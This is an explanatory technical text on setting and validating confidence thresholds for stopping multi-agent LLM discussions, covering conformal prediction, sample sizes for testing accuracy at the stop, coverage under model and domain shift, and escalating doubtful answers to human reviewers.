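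*Free-MAD* (2025) argues that stopping at agreement can prevent a correct answer from emerging later, and points out that a vote on the first answers sometimes beats the result of the discussion. Most systems choose only among the answers from the last round. A system that also kept earlier answers could continue the discussion and still return to one of them, but it would need a reliable way to choose among them.

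Whether stopping early is sensible also depends on how the models would otherwise continue, and discussion is only one option. On GSM-Hard in *The Cost of Consensus*, a single first answer from Ministral was right 24.7 percent of the time. Ten copies that discussed the problem and then voted were right 20.7 percent of the time, while ten copies that revised their answers alone and then voted were right 48.3 percent of the time.

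## Setting a confidence threshold that can be trusted

Determining how reliable a confidence threshold is requires testing the system on questions with known answers and measuring how often it is right when it stops. The system also needs a way to handle questions on which its agents' confidence never reaches the threshold.

### Choosing a threshold on labelled questions

A threshold can be chosen and tested in five steps.

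1. Collect questions like those the system will face, label them with correct answers, and split them at random into two sets.
2. Run every discussion in the first set to the round limit, even if the agents become confident early. After each round, record the group's answer, its confidence and whether the answer is right.
3. For each candidate threshold, find the first round in which confidence reaches it. The system would have returned the answer from that round.
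4. Work out the accuracy at the stop and the share of questions on which the rule stops, then pick a threshold.
5. Apply that single threshold to the second set, and treat the accuracy there as the estimate.

One run of the discussions is enough to test every threshold, because the agents have no access to the threshold. The same records show how answers change after the point where a threshold would have stopped the discussion, and therefore what is lost by stopping early.

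It matters that step 3 uses the confidence from the round in which the stop would happen. Lin and colleagues tested agents on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that combining results from all stages hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later ones. Stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone. The tasks were not discussions, but the same mistake is easy to make in a discussion, for example by setting a threshold on round 0 scores and applying it in round 3.

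Suppose the first set has 500 questions and the system needs to be right 95 percent of the time when it stops.

| Threshold | Questions on which it stops | Right answers | Accuracy at the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 430 | 374 | 87% |
| 0.90 | 340 | 313 | 92% |
| 0.95 | 220 | 211 | 96% |
| 0.99 | 90 | 87 | 97% |

The designer picks a threshold of 0.95. On 500 fresh questions, the system stops 214 times and is right 200 of those times, or 93 percent. Some drop in accuracy is normal, because a threshold that happened to do well on the first set was more likely to be picked. The 93 percent is therefore the figure to trust, and it is below the target.

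### How many stops a test needs

If a rule is correct 95 percent of the time when it stops, the chance that $n$ stops in a row are all correct is $0.95^n$. That is 5.1 percent for 58 stops and 4.8 percent for 59, so it takes at least 59 error-free stops to support a claim of at least 95 percent accuracy with 95 percent confidence. Supporting a claim of at least 99 percent accuracy with the same confidence takes 299 error-free stops.

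These numbers are counts of stops, so testing a cautious rule takes many more questions. If the rule stops on 6 percent of questions, a tester needs nearly a thousand labelled questions to see 59 stops.

Good rules often fail this test. A rule with a true accuracy of 99 percent has only a 55 percent chance of getting through 59 stops without an error. A larger test can support the same claim while allowing some mistakes, such as one error in 93 stops or two in 124. The tester has to choose the number of stops and the number of errors allowed in advance, because adding questions until the result looks good lets unreliable rules pass too often.

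The threshold must also be fixed before the test, and the second set of questions should be used to test only that threshold. If ten unrelated rules, each only 95 percent accurate, are put through the 59-stop test, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one passes.

The test is valid for a rule that checks confidence after every round, because each question counts once, as a right answer, a wrong answer or no stop, however many checks were made. The measured accuracy therefore accounts for wrong answers having several chances to pass the threshold.

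### A threshold from split conformal prediction

*From Debate to Decision* sets its threshold with split conformal prediction, a general statistical method for turning scores into sets of plausible answers. If the set contains one answer, the system acts on it. If it contains several, the system escalates by passing the question and those answers to a person.

The agents were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B. They answered 8,312 questions with up to ten options each, from eight subjects in the MMLU-Pro benchmark, then discussed them for three rounds. Each agent wrote a probability for every option, and the system averaged the three agents' probabilities (linear pooling with equal weights). In 0.77 percent of responses, the software couldn't read the probabilities, so it assigned every option the same probability. The threshold was set on half the questions in each subject and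 tested on the other half.

For each of the $n$ labelled questions, let $P_i$ be the average probability of the correct answer. The method works as follows.

1. Compute the score $s_i = 1 - P_i$, which is high when the group gave the correct answer little probability.
2. Choose an error rate $\alpha$, such as 0.05, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Let $\hat q$ be the score in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
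4. For a new question, keep every option whose average probability is at least $1 - \hat q$.

Suppose there are nine labelled questions, and the correct answers have average probabilities of 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.04. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $k$ is 8. The eighth-lowest score is $1 - 0.30 = 0.70$, so the cut-off is a probability of 0.30. If a new question has averages of 0.62 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.05 for C, the set contains A and B, and the question goes to a person. If A has 0.80 and B has 0.15, the set contains only A, and the system answers A.

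The method works because of a symmetry. If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the $n+1$ positions when all the scores are sorted together. It falls in one of the first $k$ positions with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, and

$$\frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

In that case the correct answer has an average probability of at least $1-\hat q$ and is in the set. This guarantee holds even if the agents' confidence is uncalibrated or uninformative, although poor confidence scores make the sets larger.

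In a round fixed in advance, the set is guaranteed to contain the correct answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$, averaged over questions. Coverage is the rate at which sets contain the correct answer. A coverage guarantee is weaker than a guarantee of accuracy when the discussion stops. With 95 percent coverage, five sets in 100 may miss the correct answer, and all five could be single-answer sets. If only ten of the 100 sets have a single answer, the system could be wrong on half the questions it acts on without breaking the guarantee.

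Measured coverage was close to the target. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it ranged from 93.0 to 97.6 percent across all subjects and rounds, including on two further benchmarks. When the researchers repeated the random split of the MMLU-Pro questions 20 times, average coverage stayed between 94.4 and 95.6 percent.

### Which wrong answers the method flagged

The discussions ended with 3,434 correct unanimous answers and the 586 wrong ones mentioned earlier. A system that stops at agreement would have returned all of them.

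The next table compares the conformal set with a simple rule that acts when the leading answer's average probability is at least 0.95. The last column, calculated from the counts, is the accuracy of the unanimous answers that the rule didn't flag.

| Questions | Rule | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight subjects | Conformal set | 81.9% | 31.9% | 95.7% |
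| All eight subjects | Plain 0.95 threshold | 79.4% | 26.8% | 95.4% |
| Mathematics | Conformal set | 11.4% | 0.6% | 95.3% |
| Mathematics | Plain 0.95 threshold | 60.0% | 6.3% | 97.7% |
| Law | Conformal set | 97.5% | 95.9% | 78% (14 of 18) |
| Law | Plain 0.95 threshold | 88.3% | 75.3% | 82% (85 of 104) |

Without flagging, unanimous answers were correct 85.4 percent of the time. Both rules therefore removed most of the errors, and the plain threshold did nearly as well as the conformal set while flagging fewer correct answers. *From Debate to Decision* acknowledges this and bases its case for the conformal method on the coverage guarantee and the list of candidate answers it gives a reviewer.

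In mathematics, the conformal method flagged only 4 of 35 wrong answers. The group's majority answer was already right 94 percent of the time, so the method could reach 95 percent coverage by returning that answer alone on nearly every question. Its cut-off in the last round was 0.26, so a wrong unanimous answer passed whenever no other option averaged 26 percent, as is usual once all three agents agree. The plain threshold, which was not based on the coverage target, caught 21 of the 35. A designer who wants 98 percent accuracy in mathematics should therefore not expect to get it from a 95 percent coverage target.

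Law had the opposite problem. The agents were often confidently wrong, so the method had to keep options with very low probabilities to reach 95 percent coverage. The cut-off was 0.003, and the average set contained 6.9 of the ten options, so almost every question went to a person. Of the 18 unanimous answers that the method let through, four were wrong. Eighteen answers are too few to estimate accuracy well, but they illustrate how single-answer sets can be correct less than 95 percent of the time even when overall coverage is on target.

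The researchers also tuned a threshold on the labelled half of each subject's questions, choosing the one that let through the most answers while at least 95 percent of them were right. In the last round, the unanimous answers that passed were right 95.0 percent of the time overall, by the same calculation as in the table, and between 93 and 97 percent of the time in seven of the eight subjects. In law, only about eleven answers passed, and nine were right. This is encouraging evidence that a threshold chosen on labelled questions carries over to similar new ones, as long as there are enough stops to choose it from.

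### Keeping a guarantee when the stopping round varies

The conformal guarantee holds for each round separately, so it applies if a system waits until round 3 to decide whether to act. Acting as soon as the set shrinks to one answer would save many model calls, but the guarantee doesn't cover that stopping rule.

*Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit* (Habib and Shihab, 2026) gives a simple counterexample, which can be adapted to a four-round discussion of yes/no questions whose correct answer is always "yes". In each round, the system returns only "no" on 5 percent of the questions, a different 5 percent each time, and both answers on the rest. Coverage is therefore 95 percent in every round. But a system that stops at the first single-answer set stops on 20 percent of the questions and gets them all wrong. With $L$ rounds that each have coverage $1 - \alpha$, coverage at the stop can fall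 to $1 - L\alpha$.

Real systems don't fail so badly. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the answers that the first-single-answer rule returned before the last round were right 90.0 to 96.8 percent of the time, depending on the subject. Stopping at agreement gave 67.9 to 94.9 percent. However, no theorem ensures that these measured rates will hold elsewhere.

The obvious correction is to divide the error rate among the rounds, so a total of 5 percent over four rounds allows 1.25 percent in each. At error rates this low, the agents' confident mistakes make the sets large. When *From Debate to Decision* used an error rate of 1 percent, the average set in the last round had 4.0 options in mathematics and between 7.3 and 9.2 in the other subjects. Discussion often made the sets larger, because the agents became more confident in the mistakes they didn't correct and gave the right answer almost no probability.

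Habib and Shihab propose a better correction. For each labelled question, they take the correct answer's worst score over all the rounds, then compute $\hat q$ from these worst scores. On a new question, they remove an option the first time its score exceeds $\hat q$ and never put it back. The sets can then only shrink, so every earlier set contains the final one. The final set has the usual guarantee, so the set in the round where discussion stops has it too, under any stopping rule that doesn't use the correct answer.

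The correction was tested on neural networks that can answer from an early layer instead of running all their layers. With a coverage target of 90 percent, calibrating each layer separately and then choosing among the layers gave 81.4 percent coverage. The correction raised coverage to 90.1 percent, but it also increased the average set size from 1.22 to 1.41 answers and the running time from 51 to 71 percent of the time needed to run every layer.

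The correction may suit discussions less well. A useful discussion often starts with the correct answer in the minority, as in the question about 1,003. That answer gets a poor score in round 0, which remains its worst score even if every agent later adopts it. The method then either removes the answer at the start or needs a $\hat q$ high enough to keep it, which makes every set larger. It would therefore be least efficient where discussion corrects the most mistakes. It still guarantees only coverage, not the accuracy of single answers.

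*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies a guarantee directly to discussions that stop early. The experiments used the same three models and up to four rounds. The user sets a budget $\beta$, the largest acceptable share of all questions on which the system acts and is wrong. After each round, the system does the following.

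1. It summarises the discussion by two numbers, the leading answer's average probability and its lead over the second.
2. It finds the labelled discussions that looked most similar in the same round, and works out how often their leading answer was right.
3. It subtracts one allowance for the differences between those discussions and the new one, and another for chance. The result is a cautious lower estimate of accuracy.
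4. It acts if this estimate is high enough for the budget. Otherwise it continues, and after the last round it escalates.

The allowance for chance covers every round at once, so the bound still holds when the discussion stops early. The bound depends on two assumptions that nobody can fully verify. The allowance for differences must be large enough, and the two-number summary must not omit much that bears on whether the answer is right.

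The chance allowance is also large. With $k$ similar discussions, four rounds, three possible values of $k$ and a 3 percent risk of failure, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4 \times 3 / 0.03)}{2k}},$$

which is 0.076 for 512 discussions, the most that the system considers. Even if the leading answer was right in all 512, the lower estimate could not exceed 0.924. Under the method's rule for converting budgets, a 10 percent budget requires an estimate of at least 0.95, so with these settings the system would never act.

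The budgets in the main experiment were therefore loose, between 22 and 38 percent on the four benchmarks where the method worked best. On MMLU-Pro, the system acted on 71.1 percent of questions and was right on 93.9 percent of those. It was wrong on 4.4 percent of all questions, against a budget of 38 percent. Wang and colleagues chose each budget so that errors on training questions would use at most a tenth of it, yet they present this low use of the budget as a measure of safety.

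A simple threshold, tuned to act on the same share of questions as the more elaborate method, was right 93.8 percent of the time and came within 0.4 points of that method on all four benchmarks. The paper's main comparison lists much lower accuracy for an untuned threshold, but those figures probably include questions on which the threshold was never reached, because on several benchmarks they are identical to the figures for stopping at agreement.

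For now, testing a fixed stopping rule on fresh labelled questions gives more direct evidence about accuracy at the stop. The test of 59 stops needs no assumption about similar discussions, but like every method here, it requires future use to resemble the test.

### When the questions or the models change

First, the questions can change. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, set thresholds on one of 17 exam subjects and used them on another. They tested all 272 ordered pairs with 16 open models and a 90 percent coverage target. Every model's coverage was well below 90 percent on some pairs, and several models missed the target on more than half the pairs. The models are old, but the reason for the failure isn't specific to them.

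Cut-offs can differ widely between subjects, as mathematics and law show. With $\alpha = 0.10$, the law cut-off in the last round was 0.016, so the correct answer had an average probability of about 1.6 percent or less on a tenth of the labelled law questions. The mathematics cut-off of 0.26, applied to the law questions, would have dropped the correct answer on all of these and on many more. Harder questions also lower accuracy when the discussion stops, as shown earlier.

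One remedy gives more weight to labelled questions that resemble the new ones. Lin, Li and their coauthors trained a classifier to distinguish labelled questions from new ones by their text, and used its output to set the weights. This raised median coverage for every model and made the sets somewhat larger. The method requires a batch of the new questions but not their answers. Labelling some of the new questions is still better where people can do it, because the weights can't show that the agents are worse at a subject than their scores suggest.

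The model can also change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and the trained model the same and varied only the temperature and the numerical precision, which operators often lower to save memory. On MMLU-Pro, with eight small models and a 90 percent target, average coverage was 90.2 percent when the settings matched those used to set the threshold and 63.9 percent when they differed. On a commonsense benchmark, coverage fell less, from 91.2 to 82.7 percent. The scores came from token probabilities, which temperature changes directly, so self-reports may be less sensitive to temperature.

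Further training can do similar damage, and monitoring accuracy alone may not reveal it. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, trained open models on one task after another and kept using the original thresholds. In the worst case, coverage fell from 92 to 61 percent while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Setting new thresholds with 200 labelled examples per task typically brought coverage back to within two points of the target. In one set of experiments, coverage fell short of the target by 1.8 points with separate thresholds for each task and by 5.6 points with a single shared threshold.

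All three studies tested single models. In a discussion, any of several models can change, and because each model reads what the others wrote, a new version of one also changes the others' prompts. Users of closed models may not control when updates happen. It makes sense to keep a set of labelled questions and repeat the test whenever a model, prompt or setting changes.

*From Debate to Decision* tried this with a second group, in which Amazon Nova Pro replaced Qwen-3 32B and the discussion ran for one more round. The researchers set new thresholds for five subjects. Coverage was near the 95 percent target in most subjects but between 90.5 and 92.6 percent in physics. The conformal method flagged 77.4 percent of the wrong unanimous answers, compared with 81.9 percent for the first group. The procedure mostly worked for the second group, but the physics result shows why the fresh test in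 step 5 is necessary after recalibration too.

### Discrimination after the discussion

A threshold set on labelled questions can't separate right answers from wrong ones unless the agents' confidence differs between them. After three rounds, 73.2 percent of the right unanimous answers and 20.6 percent of the wrong ones had an average probability of at least 0.95, so the threshold multiplied the odds of a right answer by 3.6. These scores were much more informative than the near-useless ones from identical small agents in *The Cost of Consensus*. This may be because the three models were larger and different from one another, and because they spread their probability over all the options instead of reporting one number.

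The multiplier ranged from about 1.5 in economics to 6.3 in psychology, and was a little over 2 in mathematics and law. The overall figure therefore overstates how well the threshold works in economics, mathematics and law, and a system that handles several kinds of question should report a separate figure for each.

### Passing questions to a person

The gains in accuracy all come from leaving some questions unanswered. If the system has to answer every question, flagging an answer as doubtful doesn't improve it, and the overall accuracy is the same as the discussion's.

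Escalation sends many correct answers to the reviewer. The conformal method flagged 39 percent of all unanimous answers: 480 wrong ones and about 1,095 right ones. A reviewer would therefore check 3.3 answers for each error found, compared with 3.0 under the plain 0.95 threshold. The reviewer also has to be better than the agents at the questions the agents find hard. In law, that would mean hiring lawyers to check nearly everything.

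The list of candidates could make the reviewer's job easier in some subjects. In the last round, the average set had 1.3 options in physics and 1.7 in economics, so a reviewer who received several candidates would often have only two or three to compare. But with 5 percent error, the correct answer is sometimes missing from the list, so reviewers need to know that they can choose "none of these".
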